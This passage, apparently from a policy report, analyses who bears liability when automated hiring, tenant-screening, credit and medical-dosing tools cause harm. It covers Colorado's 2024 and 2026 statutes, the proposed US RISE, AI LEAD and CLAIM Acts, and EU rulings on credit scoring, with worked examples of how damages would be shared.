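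The statute also gave a company an affirmative defense if it could prove that it had discovered and cured a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and that it otherwise followed a recognized risk framework. The statute named two frameworks that a company could follow together, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. Both describe how an organization should manage risks, but neither sets a maximum disparity. The requirement to find and fix violations was more useful than the framework requirement because it rewarded a company for acting on what it learned.

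This defense, too, worked only against the attorney general. A company that found discrimination had to report it, and could then face private suits over the same facts. The statute exempted impact assessments held by the attorney general from Colorado's open-records law, but not these reports. A company that feared private suits would therefore still have had some reason not to search thoroughly for discrimination.

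### Replaced before it took effect

The 2024 duties were due to start on February 1, 2026. A later bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning measures effective no later than June 30, 2026, to increase transparency*, originally would have replaced them with disclosure rules and made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable, so an injured person could collect the full amount from either. Legislators removed those provisions and only postponed the start to June 30, 2026.

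In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the 2024 statute. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal judge temporarily blocked its enforcement on April 27. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. Read literally, the new statute repeals the old one only from January 1, 2027, six months after the old duties were due to begin. The court order therefore still mattered after the signing. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the 2024 statute as never implemented. Nobody therefore knows whether its impact assessments would have uncovered much discrimination or mostly produced paperwork.

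### What the 2026 statute requires

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires a developer to tell deployers what its tool is for, what kinds of data it was trained on, and which harmful uses and limitations the developer knows about. The developer must also explain how to use and monitor the tool, and announce material updates. If it withholds information that a deployer needs for its own notices, it must say so, which the 2024 statute did not require.

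The 2026 statute requires developers to disclose only "known" limitations, while the 2024 statute also covered reasonably foreseeable ones. It also no longer requires them to describe how they evaluated the tool for discrimination. A developer that has never compared the tool's results across groups has no known disparity to disclose and can comply without mentioning the subject.

The deployer must tell people in advance that it uses such a tool, and a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of turning someone down, it must describe the decision and the tool's part in it and explain how that person can find out more. The person can correct wrong data and ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be able to overrule the tool and must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind its output. This gives an employer some reason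 to buy a tool it can explain, though an employer whose vendor reveals nothing may argue that a proper review isn't commercially reasonable.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030, if a violation can be cured, a company generally gets 60 days to do so before enforcement, unless it violated the statute knowingly or repeatedly.

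The liability rules are a larger change. They cover suits under Colorado's existing discrimination laws over decisions that an automated tool materially influenced. A court can hold the developer, the deployer or both liable, according to their relative fault. Neither complying with SB 26-189 nor having used an automated tool is a defense to such a suit.

| | 2024 statute | 2026 statute |
|---|---|---|
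| Limitations the developer must disclose | Known or reasonably foreseeable | Known |
| Account of how the developer evaluated the tool for discrimination | Required | Not required |
| Deployer's impact assessment and yearly review | Required, except for some small deployers | Not required |
| What compliance earns | A presumption of reasonable care against the attorney general | No protection from discrimination claims |
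| Developer's liability to applicants | Left to other law | By relative fault, for intended uses only |
| Indemnity for a company's own discrimination | Not addressed | Void, with an exception for unintended uses |

A Colorado applicant may not need the agency theory from *Mobley*, because she can cite a statute under which a developer "may be held liable". The developer will probably reply that SB 26-189 creates no new private right to sue, so she still needs a provision of existing law that covers the developer. Courts have not yet had to choose between these readings. The developer's reading would give the rules on sharing fault much less effect.

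### A tool for engineers, used on sales staff

Suppose a vendor documents a hiring tool as intended for ranking engineers, and an employer uses it to rank applicants for sales jobs. Of 200 men, 80 advance (40 percent), and of 200 women, 48 do (24 percent), so the women's rate is 0.60 times the men's. The rejected women sue under Colorado's discrimination law, and a court finds the practice unlawful and awards them $400,000 in back pay.

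Under the 2024 statute, the vendor would have had no duty of reasonable care for the sales jobs, because ranking sales staff was not an intended or contracted use. But the vendor would also have had to describe foreseeable uses in its documentation. A company that hires engineers usually hires salespeople too, so the attorney general might have faulted the vendor for leaving out that use.

The employer's duty would have covered the sales jobs whatever the vendor intended. The first yearly review should have revealed the ratio of 0.60. If the employer then dropped the tool and could show that it followed a recognized framework, it would have had a defense against the attorney general. If it kept the tool, it would have struggled to show reasonable care. The women could have sued the employer in either case, and might have obtained the impact assessment as evidence. The statute did not settle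 whether they could also sue the vendor.

Under the 2026 statute, the vendor isn't liable for the sales jobs if it didn't market or set up the tool for them. In that case, the employer owes the whole $400,000. It may also have to pay the vendor's legal costs if their contract contains an indemnity, because the ban on indemnities makes an exception for unintended uses when the developer has met its documentation duties. That seems fair to an employer that ignored a clear warning. HUD's 2019 draft would have protected a landlord that used a model as intended, whereas Colorado protects the developer when a customer uses its tool in a way it didn't intend.

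### The same tool, sold for sales jobs

Now suppose the vendor advertised the tool for sales jobs as well. The women can seek to hold both companies liable. The court finds that the vendor trained the tool on the records of mostly male sales teams and never tested it on women, and that the employer never looked at its own results. It assigns 60 percent of the fault to the vendor and 40 percent to the employer, so the vendor's share is $240,000 and the employer's is $160,000.

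Under the contract, the employer must indemnify the vendor against discrimination claims, as vendors often require. Without the 2026 rule, the employer would pay the full $400,000. The rule voids this promise for the vendor's own discrimination, so the vendor must bear its $240,000. It also stops the vendor from covering the employer's $160,000. A promise by the vendor to reimburse the employer for harm the vendor caused probably remains valid, since the rule targets liability for a party's "own acts or omissions". Holland & Knight (2026) told businesses that the change requires them to review their AI vendor contracts immediately.

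If the vendor can't pay, how much the women recover depends on whether they can collect the vendor's share from the employer. SB 26-189 leaves that question to existing law, whereas the earlier bill, as introduced, would have let them collect the full amount from either company.

Fault is also an awkward measure for disparate impact, which doesn't require anyone to have been careless. SB 26-189 doesn't define relative fault or state whether failing to test counts as fault. If failing to test counts, a vendor that never compared its tool's results for men and women would probably bear a larger share of the liability, and so would an employer that never asked for the comparison. If courts consider only who knew about the problem, both companies would be better off not knowing.

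Sharing fault could at least reveal more information once a case has started. An employer facing the full $400,000 can cut its share to $160,000 by proving the vendor caused most of the problem, so it has good reason to demand the vendor's training records and test results.

### Why a developer would define its uses narrowly

The two versions of the sales case differ by $240,000 for the vendor, depending on what it intended and advertised. A developer can therefore reduce its liability, and the amount it has to test, by writing "for ranking software engineers only", even if it expects many customers to rank everyone who applies. It also has a reason not to monitor its customers, because its documentation must include harmful or inappropriate uses only if it knows of them.

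A narrow statement of intended use doesn't always protect the developer. The natural reading of SB 26-189 is that a developer can be liable for any use it intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. If the developer advertises on its website that the tool ranks candidates for any job, or its staff set up the employer's sales postings, a narrow statement in the manual won't help much. Plaintiffs could look for evidence of such marketing or setup in sales emails and the tool's settings.

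A narrow statement can also be useful to the employer. If it honestly describes where the vendor has tested the tool, the employer learns that it alone bears the risk of using the tool for sales staff, which gives it a strong reason to run its own test or buy something else. A large employer might insist that the vendor add sales jobs to the contract, but a small one would probably have to accept the vendor's wording.

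The ban on indemnities has the opposite effect, because a developer must pay its own share of the damages for every use it claims, whatever the contract says. This gives developers more reason to test those uses, but also to claim fewer of them. Many will probably test their tools well for a few uses and disclaim the rest.

Developers can still limit their losses by buying insurance, charging more or restricting audits by contract. They can probably also cap what they owe a customer, though a customer might argue that a very low cap effectively holds the developer harmless.

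### What disappeared with the impact assessments

According to Davis Polk, the 2026 statute dropped several requirements, including risk-management programs, impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care. Losing the presumption of reasonable care does little harm to deployers, because it protected them only against a duty that no longer exists. The assessments and yearly reviews are a greater loss, because they would have made an employer examine its tool before anyone sued. In the sales example, the employer might now learn about the 0.60 ratio only from the women's lawyers.

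Applicants also lose possible evidence under the 2026 statute. It requires companies to keep records for three years to show that they complied, such as version numbers and lists of changes, but does not require them to record how many men and women a tool advanced. Women bringing a disparate-impact claim must prove the disparity first, so an employer that keeps no such figures may be safer under the statute than one that keeps them.

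Many impact assessments might have been as shallow as New York City's bias audits, since the 2024 statute did not prescribe a calculation. Developers may also take the threat of damages more seriously than a documentation duty enforced by one busy state office. But applicants must prove their case to win damages, and the assessments would have helped them do that. Combining the 2024 assessments with the 2026 liability rules would probably have produced more testing than either statute alone.

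### The rules and xAI's lawsuit

The attorney general's rules could restore some of the lost information. According to Ogletree Deakins, his office asked during the rulemaking whether developers should disclose their tests, methods and results. The developer rules in the August 11 draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), did not require this, but they did require developers to name the types of decisions their tool was and was not intended for. "Hiring" may count as one type, so a developer could comply without distinguishing engineers from sales staff. It would then have trouble arguing that sales jobs were an unintended use.

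The August draft also narrowed the trade-secret exception. A developer that withheld required information would have had to cite its legal authority and meet the requirement in another way that did not reveal the secret. A company that built its product on another developer's tool would have had to obtain that developer's documentation and pass it on. Applicants would have received the principal reasons for a refusal and any score that contributed to it.

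The attorney general's office revised the draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. EPIC and two other consumer groups urged stronger rules. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least twelve months to comply. The office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw pointed out that this offer would not bind it later.

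The attorney general adopted the final rules on November 19, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026). The rules presume that a tool's ranking or score of an applicant materially influenced the decision if the employer reviewed it before or while deciding. An employer can be exempt from New York City's audit law if it gives an interview as much weight as the score, but that would probably not be enough in Colorado. The presumption might also help plaintiffs against developers, because a developer is liable only if its tool materially influenced the decision. If courts apply the presumption in discrimination suits, Workday's argument that recruiters make the decisions would be harder to win in Colorado.

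xAI's suit was still pending on October 8, with enforcement suspended, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. It began as a challenge to the 2024 statute, so xAI would presumably have to amend its complaint to attack the replacement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that the case could delay the new statute. No court appears to have done so by early December, so SB 26-189 is still due to take effect on January 1, 2027, although Congress could displace state laws of this kind.

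### Texas and California

Texas protects both companies much more. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under the act, a disparate impact alone does not prove that intent. Only the Texas attorney general can enforce the act, and in the sales example he would lose unless one of the companies meant to disadvantage women. The women could still sue under ordinary employment law.

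The Texas act also contains a defense for a company that discovers a violation through testing, including adversarial testing. Colorado's 2024 defense also required the company to cure the violation, but the Texas clause mentions only discovery. The Texas clause may reassure a company that fears a bad test result will look like proof of intent, but it gives companies little new reason to test, because the act doesn't penalize unintended disparities. Another clause gives a company some protection when someone else, such as a developer's customer, uses its system in a prohibited way.

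California's AB 316, also in force since January 2026, bars a different defense, that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. It applies to defendants that developed, modified or used the system. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and blame another company under comparative fault. The employer in the sales example could therefore blame the vendor that trained the software, but not the software itself. AB 316 would have changed little in the cases against CoreLogic and Workday, because both companies blamed their customers' decisions, not the autonomy of their software.

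## Bills in the US Congress on developer and deployer liability

Members of Congress have proposed several laws on who should pay when an AI model causes harm. The RISE Act would protect developers of tools that professionals use from liability, if the developers publish certain documents. The AI LEAD Act would treat developers much like manufacturers and let most deployers leave a lawsuit. The CLAIM Act would make developers pay even if they had been careful. None has become law, and any that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

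One injury shows how the three differ. A clinic buys a model that recommends doses of a blood thinner. The maker's engineers discover that it recommends too high a dose for patients with weak kidneys, but the maker does not tell its customers. Six months later, a doctor at the clinic follows a recommendation, and the patient has a serious bleed that costs her $900,000.

### The RISE Act: immunity in return for documents

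Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *RISE Act of 2025* on June 12, 2025. The bill would make a developer immune from civil liability for its product's errors when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. The professional must have a license, owe clients a duty of care and exercise independent judgment when using the product. Doctors and lawyers qualify, but landlords and recruiters generally don't.

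Many states license property managers, however. A tenant-screening company might argue that a licensed manager who uses its score for a landlord is a professional serving a client. The rejected tenant is not the client, but the immunity isn't limited to claims by clients. The tenant could answer that a manager who only applies a cutoff exercises no independent judgment, and that a disparity between groups isn't an "error" as the bill defines it.

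To qualify, the developer must provide three things:

1. A public model card, which describes the training data sources, how the developer evaluated the product, how well it performed, its intended uses, its limitations and its safeguards.
2. A public model specification, which contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior. These include hidden prompts, guiding documents used in training and the rubrics given to people who rate its answers.
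3. Clear documentation for professionals on known limitations, ways the product fails and appropriate uses.

The developer may redact only the specification, and only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety. It must justify each redaction in writing, but the bill does not assign any agency to check the justification, so the first review might come in a lawsuit. In *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, VentureBeat expected industry lobbyists to press for broader redaction rights.

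The developer has 30 days to update its documents after it releases a new version or discovers a new and material failure. If it misses the deadline, it loses immunity only for later harm that the missing update caused. It never has immunity for recklessness or willful misconduct.

The bill's definition of a developer includes a company that sells somebody else's model under its own brand. To get immunity, that company would need to publish the model's training data sources and evaluation methods, so it would have a reason to demand them from the original developer. A vendor-reliance defense gives the buyer no similar reason to request this information.

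AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* lists no cosponsors and no action after the bill's introduction. The bill seems to have stayed in the Senate Commerce Committee, and its planned effective date, December 1, 2025, has passed.

### Can a doctor use the documents to judge one dose?

Suppose the dosing model is right for 97 percent of patients overall, but only 79 percent of the one in ten who have weak kidneys, compared with 99 percent of everyone else. A model card that gives only the overall figure would make the model look safe for every patient. If the card reports the two groups separately, the doctor learns to check doses for patients with weak kidneys, but she still can't tell from the card whether a particular dose is one of the 21 in 100 that are wrong.

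To judge a particular answer, a professional needs another way to check it or an accurate explanation of how the model reached it. A lawyer whose research tool cites a case can look the case up in a minute. A doctor can compare a dose with a published table, but may have no comparable check for a model that predicts cancer from a scan. The RISE Act would help professionals decide when to trust a tool, but it wouldn't require the tool to explain individual outputs.

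The specification would probably help least with the kind of model that landlords and lenders buy. A specification reveals a lot about a chatbot because the developer gives the chatbot written instructions. A scoring model fitted to past records may have hardly any written instructions, and the definition doesn't clearly cover the weight it gives each factor.

The bill also requires a developer's model card to be at least as rigorous as those of its peers. If no maker of dosing models reports results by kidney function, a developer can leave them out and still qualify.

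### What the RISE Act does for a developer that never tests

In the clinic's case, the maker would probably lose its immunity because it knew about the failure for six months and didn't update its documentation. The patient could then sue the maker under ordinary state law, as well as the clinic for malpractice. She would have to show that the missing warning caused her injury, so the maker might argue that the clinic never read the documentation.

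If the maker had warned its customers within 30 days, it would have kept its immunity, and the doctor would probably have lowered the dose. The maker therefore has a lot to gain by disclosing a known failure. But a patient injured 20 days after the maker discovered the failure might be unable to recover damages from the maker, because the deadline would not yet have passed.

The result is worse if the maker never tested the model on patients with weak kidneys. The maker then has no known failure to disclose and is probably immune, unless a court considers the lack of testing reckless. The doctor also has a good defense, since malpractice usually requires carelessness and nothing in the documents warned her, so the patient may recover nothing. A maker that does test may discover a failure that it has to publish.

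Supporters could reply that doctors remain liable and will therefore prefer tools with good test results. De Chiara and colleagues found that liability on the professional alone can work well if customers can observe a tool's accuracy, and the model card is an attempt to make that accuracy observable. But in their analysis the professional is liable for harm that follows from not checking, while doctors can often avoid liability by following usual practice. If usual practice is to trust the model, doctors will have little reason to pay more for a better-tested one.

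The Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis argues in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* that current law exposes developers to legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that differing state rules discourage investment. These arguments support limiting a developer's liability for a doctor's mistakes more strongly than they support excusing the developer's own failure to test, which the doctor can't correct.

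### The AI LEAD Act: the developer as manufacturer

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the U.S. Senate on September 29, 2025. The bill would create a federal claim against developers for physical, financial, reputational and some psychological harm. A plaintiff could win by proving that the developer designed the product carelessly, failed to give adequate warnings, broke an express promise about the product, or sold it in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. On the last ground, the developer would be liable even if it had taken all possible care.

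The definition of "design" includes testing and auditing, so a patient could argue that the maker was careless for never testing the dosing model on people with weak kidneys. To claim a failure to warn, she must show that the maker knew of the risk or reasonably should have foreseen it. Ignorance of a risk protects the maker much less here than under the RISE Act, where the documentation covers only known failures.

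To prove a design defect, the patient usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. She might propose adding kidney function as an input. As with a less discriminatory alternative, much of the evidence for it is in the developer's files. The bill lets a court infer a defect without proof of exactly what went wrong, if the accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. That would help her if the model is opaque, but even a good model gets some doses wrong, and the maker would argue that one bad dose doesn't suggest a defect.

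A rejected tenant might be able to bring the same claim against a screening company, since the bill's definition of AI covers statistical models and losing an apartment can cause financial harm. The tenant would still have to prove that the company's conduct proximately caused the rejection, which was the obstacle in the CoreLogic appeal. Carelessness in testing would probably be easier to argue than an "unreasonably dangerous" product, which is an awkward description of a tenant score.

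### When the deployer can leave the case

Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer is liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the product, or if it intentionally misuses the product and thereby causes the harm. A modification is substantial only if the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated it and it changes the product's purpose, function, design or use. A change that only reduces risk doesn't count. The clinic could therefore cap the model's doses without becoming a developer, whereas a landlord that asked for a safer model might have lost its defense under HUD's 2019 draft.

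A use that the developer intended is neither a modification nor a misuse. If the clinic used the model as intended and asked to be dismissed from the case, the court would have to dismiss it, as long as the developer was a party to the case, subject to the court's jurisdiction and able to pay the likely judgment. The clinic wouldn't have to show that it had tested the model or read the warnings. Even if it had known about the overdoses, it could still be dismissed as long as its use didn't amount to intentional misuse.

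This is close to a vendor-reliance defense, except that the patient keeps a defendant who can pay. If the maker is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the clinic may have to pay everything the maker would have owed. The clinic can seek reimbursement from the maker, but a claim against a bankrupt company may be worth little. Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers, which would make them easier to sue but wouldn't guarantee that they can pay.

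The clinic's reason to test therefore depends heavily on the maker's finances. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of the $900,000 injury, and a $20,000 test would prevent it. If the clinic were sure to bear the loss, its expected loss would be $45,000, so it would run the test. If it had to pay only when the maker couldn't, and the chance of that were 10 percent, its expected loss would be $4,500, so it would skip the test and could check the maker's insurance for less.

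The clinic's right to dismissal covers only suits under the AI LEAD Act, and the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict, so the patient could probably still sue the doctor or clinic for malpractice. A landlord dismissed from an AI LEAD case would likewise still have to answer a claim under the Fair Housing Act. The bill expressly allows stronger state protections, which would weaken a clinic's argument that malpractice liability conflicts with its right to dismissal.

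If both companies contributed to the harm, the bill makes each one "jointly and severally liable" for the portion that its own conduct caused. Courts would have to decide whether the reference to portions stops the patient from collecting the full amount from either company.

The AI LEAD Act also bars a developer from using a contract to make a deployer waive rights, to dictate where or how it may sue, or to unreasonably limit liability for harm the product causes. A liability cap equal to one month's subscription would probably be unenforceable. It is less certain whether the bill would bar an indemnity, because an indemnity moves the cost to the deployer without limiting what the injured person can recover. Colorado's 2026 statute addresses such indemnities directly. The AI LEAD Act also doesn't clearly stop a developer from restricting audits.

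### The comparison with innocent sellers

Many states already release a shop that only sold a defective product if the injured person can sue the manufacturer. In Illinois, a seller that identifies the manufacturer can leave a product liability case once the manufacturer has answered the complaint, but the plaintiff can bring the seller back if the manufacturer can't pay. Texas generally protects a seller that didn't make the product. Its exceptions include sellers that altered the product or helped design it, and cases where the manufacturer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction.

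Both states also deny this protection to a seller that actually knew of the defect. The exception is fair to the injured person, but it gives a seller some reason not to investigate. The AI LEAD Act has no such exception for deployers. A clinic that tests the model therefore keeps its right to dismissal whatever it finds, which removes one reason to avoid testing. But the clinic keeps that right even if it finds the flaw and continues to use the model as intended.

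Innocent-seller laws also suit shops better than clinics. A shop that sells a boxed ladder doesn't control how the buyer uses it, but a clinic decides which patients a model assesses and whether to follow its advice, and sees what happens to them afterward. A landlord similarly chooses the cutoff score for applicants and sees who gets an apartment. Releasing a deployer from the case also makes records of these decisions and outcomes harder to get, because the plaintiff has to obtain them from a company that is no longer a party.

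A closer match would release deployers only if they had used the product carefully and passed on signs of trouble. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has instead drafted model legislation for the most advanced AI systems that treats the developer as the manufacturer. Courts could also hold distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable, with shares based on what each contributed to the harm. The bill would void contracts that shift the developer's liability to other businesses.

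### The CLAIM Act: liability without carelessness

Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act on October 7, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. A discussion draft invites comments before a bill is formally introduced, and hers still seemed to be at that stage in early December. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The patient is such a third party because she has no contract with the maker of the dosing model.

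Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The patient would then not need the engineers' emails to show that the developer was careless, and the developer could not defend itself by pointing to its tests. She would normally still have to prove that the product caused the harm, which can be difficult if a sick patient might have bled anyway.

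Trahan presented the draft as a response to harm caused by AI agents, which are systems that take actions themselves. A model that enters a drug order would fit that description better than one that shows a doctor a number. If the law covered only agents, a developer could avoid it by leaving the final step to the customer, much as hiring-software vendors can stress that recruiters make the final decision.

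The effect on deployers would depend on whether the law replaced malpractice and other state claims. If those claims survived, the patient could sue both the developer and the clinic, and the clinic would still have a reason to supervise the model. If developer liability replaced them, the clinic would have little financial reason to look for mistakes, as in De Chiara and colleagues' analysis.

Hawley has also proposed a narrower bill with Senator Chris Murphy. Stanciuc describes it as making developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. The bill is therefore based on fault, unlike the CLAIM Act, and would not help the clinic's patient.

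### Who pays for the overdose

The table applies the three proposals to the clinic's case and two variations. The results are based on the assumptions that the maker can pay, the clinic used the model as intended and the CLAIM Act would cover the model. The patient's malpractice claim against the clinic is separate, and it is unclear whether it would survive under the CLAIM Act.

| What the maker did | RISE Act | AI LEAD Act | CLAIM Act draft |
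|---|---|---|---|
| Knew of the failure and hid it | Loses immunity; pays if the patient wins under state law | Pays | Pays |
| Warned the clinic in time | Immune | Has a good answer on warnings, but may still pay for a defect | May still pay |
| Never tested for it | Probably immune unless reckless | May pay for careless testing or a defect | Pays |

In these cases, the bills differ in how they reward the maker for testing and for disclosure. Under the RISE Act, a warning is worth up to $900,000 to a maker that already knows of the failure, but there is no such reward for finding the failure. Under the CLAIM Act, the maker gains from testing because it pays for failures it doesn't find, and it gains from a warning only if the warning prevents injuries. The AI LEAD Act gives the maker reasons to test and to warn, although the patient has to prove more than under the CLAIM Act.

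Under the RISE Act, the clinic gains most from running its own test if a careful clinic would have run one, because malpractice may be the patient's only claim. Under the AI LEAD Act, testing mainly protects the clinic from malpractice claims and from the risk that the maker goes bankrupt.

### Support and objections

In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley), Durbin argues that letting victims sue will force AI companies to design for safety. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, supports the AI LEAD Act because it would let people hurt by AI go before a judge and jury, as they can with other products. Trial lawyers would also gain work from the bill. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and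 former White House AI adviser David Sacks also favor holding developers financially responsible, but argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules.

Existing law may not be adequate for that job. Eastland found few precedents on who pays for damage by AI agents or how careful developers must be. Stanciuc cites law professor Gabriel Weil's warning that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, with nobody liable under current law. These concerns are about agents acting on their own. When a landlord relies on a score or a clinic relies on a dosing model, a court can usually examine a person's or company's decision, but getting evidence about the model is harder.

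Developers can object that the AI LEAD Act is very broad. It covers any software that uses statistical or other computational methods to support predictions or decisions, which might include a simple spreadsheet formula. It would also apply to suits filed after it became law, even if the harm happened before then. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* warns that this retroactive reach raises due process and fairness concerns. Applying the law to earlier harm also does little for safety, since a developer can no longer do pre-sale testing on a model it sold in 2024.

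In *Durbin, Hawley Join to Introduce Products Liability Cause of Action Bill*, the health-care law firm Hooper Lundy predicts that the AI LEAD Act, which would also cover AI in health care, will bring more design-defect claims against developers and might make them reveal more about their systems. This disclosure would come through litigation rather than a duty like the one in the RISE Act, so plaintiffs would see the developer's files only after suing, often under a confidentiality order. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill as introduced, and it seems to have made no further progress.

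### Which state claims would survive

Preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law, could matter as much as any of the new claims. Under Lummis's RISE Act, a developer that qualifies for immunity would also be protected from state claims, except those for fraud, knowing misrepresentation or conduct outside professional use. The bill creates no federal claim to replace them. It is still much narrower than the moratorium on state AI rules that Congress considered in 2025. PYMNTS notes that it concerns liability instead of design, covers only professional use and attaches conditions to the protection. The AI LEAD Act, by contrast, sets a federal minimum that states may exceed.

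The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, is one of the drafts that fall between them. It would impose a duty of care on developers and deployers and preempt some state AI rules. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) notes that the draft would let states give more protection and might leave much of their general consumer law in place.

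In June, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A court might have to decide whether a rule like Colorado's, which makes developers liable for a share of the damages for discrimination, regulates development or only its consequences. If the rule were preempted and nothing replaced it, a rejected applicant could still sue the employer but would have a harder case against the vendor.

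Senate negotiators were working in September on another bill that would override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The bill's text had not been published, so its effect on ordinary injury suits was unclear. A duty aimed at catastrophes would do little for the patient with weak kidneys, and she would be worse off if she lost her state claims in exchange.

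### Protection for reporting incidents

The federal government has also considered protecting companies that report failures. On October 9, the White House's Super Intelligence Force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm or face unspecified consequences. In November, the task force reportedly shifted from threats to incentives. It advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily report critical security incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, written for a software company's news page.

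This would reduce one reason to hide a failure, but only if the company fears regulators more than private suits. Limits on regulatory liability wouldn't stop an injured person from suing or asking for the report as evidence. A dosing error may not count as a security incident, and a report to an agency doesn't by itself warn the clinics using the model. The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Obernolte introduced in July, would make developers of the most powerful systems report dangerous incidents to the government and submit to independent safety reviews, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Outside reviewers could find failures that a developer would rather not look for, but most tenant-scoring and dosing models wouldn't be powerful enough to fall under the bill.

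## European law on scores and software supplied by others

US screening companies have argued that they only supply a score and that the landlord decides. A German credit-scoring company made the same argument under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and lost. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions about people and entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A new EU directive, effective December 9, 2026, makes software companies liable without fault, but mainly for physical injuries and damaged property.

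### A credit score that counts as a decision

SCHUFA predicts whether people will repay their debts and sells the predictions to banks and other businesses. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but claimed that the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to intervene, so OQ went to court.

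In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability of repayment. SCHUFA's scoring was plainly automated, and its effects were significant because, as the German court had found, banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

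The court wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have made no decision and so wouldn't owe OQ an explanation. The bank might owe her one but generally couldn't give it, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Under the judgment, a company in SCHUFA's position may produce such scores only if an exception applies. The decision must be necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. She must also be able to give her side, contest the result and have a human intervene.

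CoreLogic won its US case because the landlord's choices came between its product and the rejection. The European court gave less weight to the customer's role, but it was deciding who must justify and explain automated processing, whereas the US case concerned liability for discrimination. The European ruling itself awarded OQ no damages.

The Court of Justice of the European Union explained in its press release that the rule also depends on customers, since it covers scoring in so far as they give the score a determining role. A scoring company could therefore try to avoid the rule by encouraging banks to treat the score as one factor among several. Employers can avoid New York City's audit law in a similar way.

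### What the person learns and what a court may see

An Austrian case also involved a plea of trade secrecy like SCHUFA's. A mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit insufficient. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

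An Austrian court ruled this explanation inadequate in 2019, but Dun & Bradstreet added nothing to it, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK sued again. A court-appointed expert concluded that she needed the data used about her, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so CK could check whether its explanation was true.

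In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles a company actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand either. A company must still explain its model even if the model is complex. The court suggested that a company might meet this duty by telling the person how different data would have changed the result. For example, if a person's score were 410 and the cutoff 450, the company might tell them that five years at their address instead of one would have raised their score to 470.

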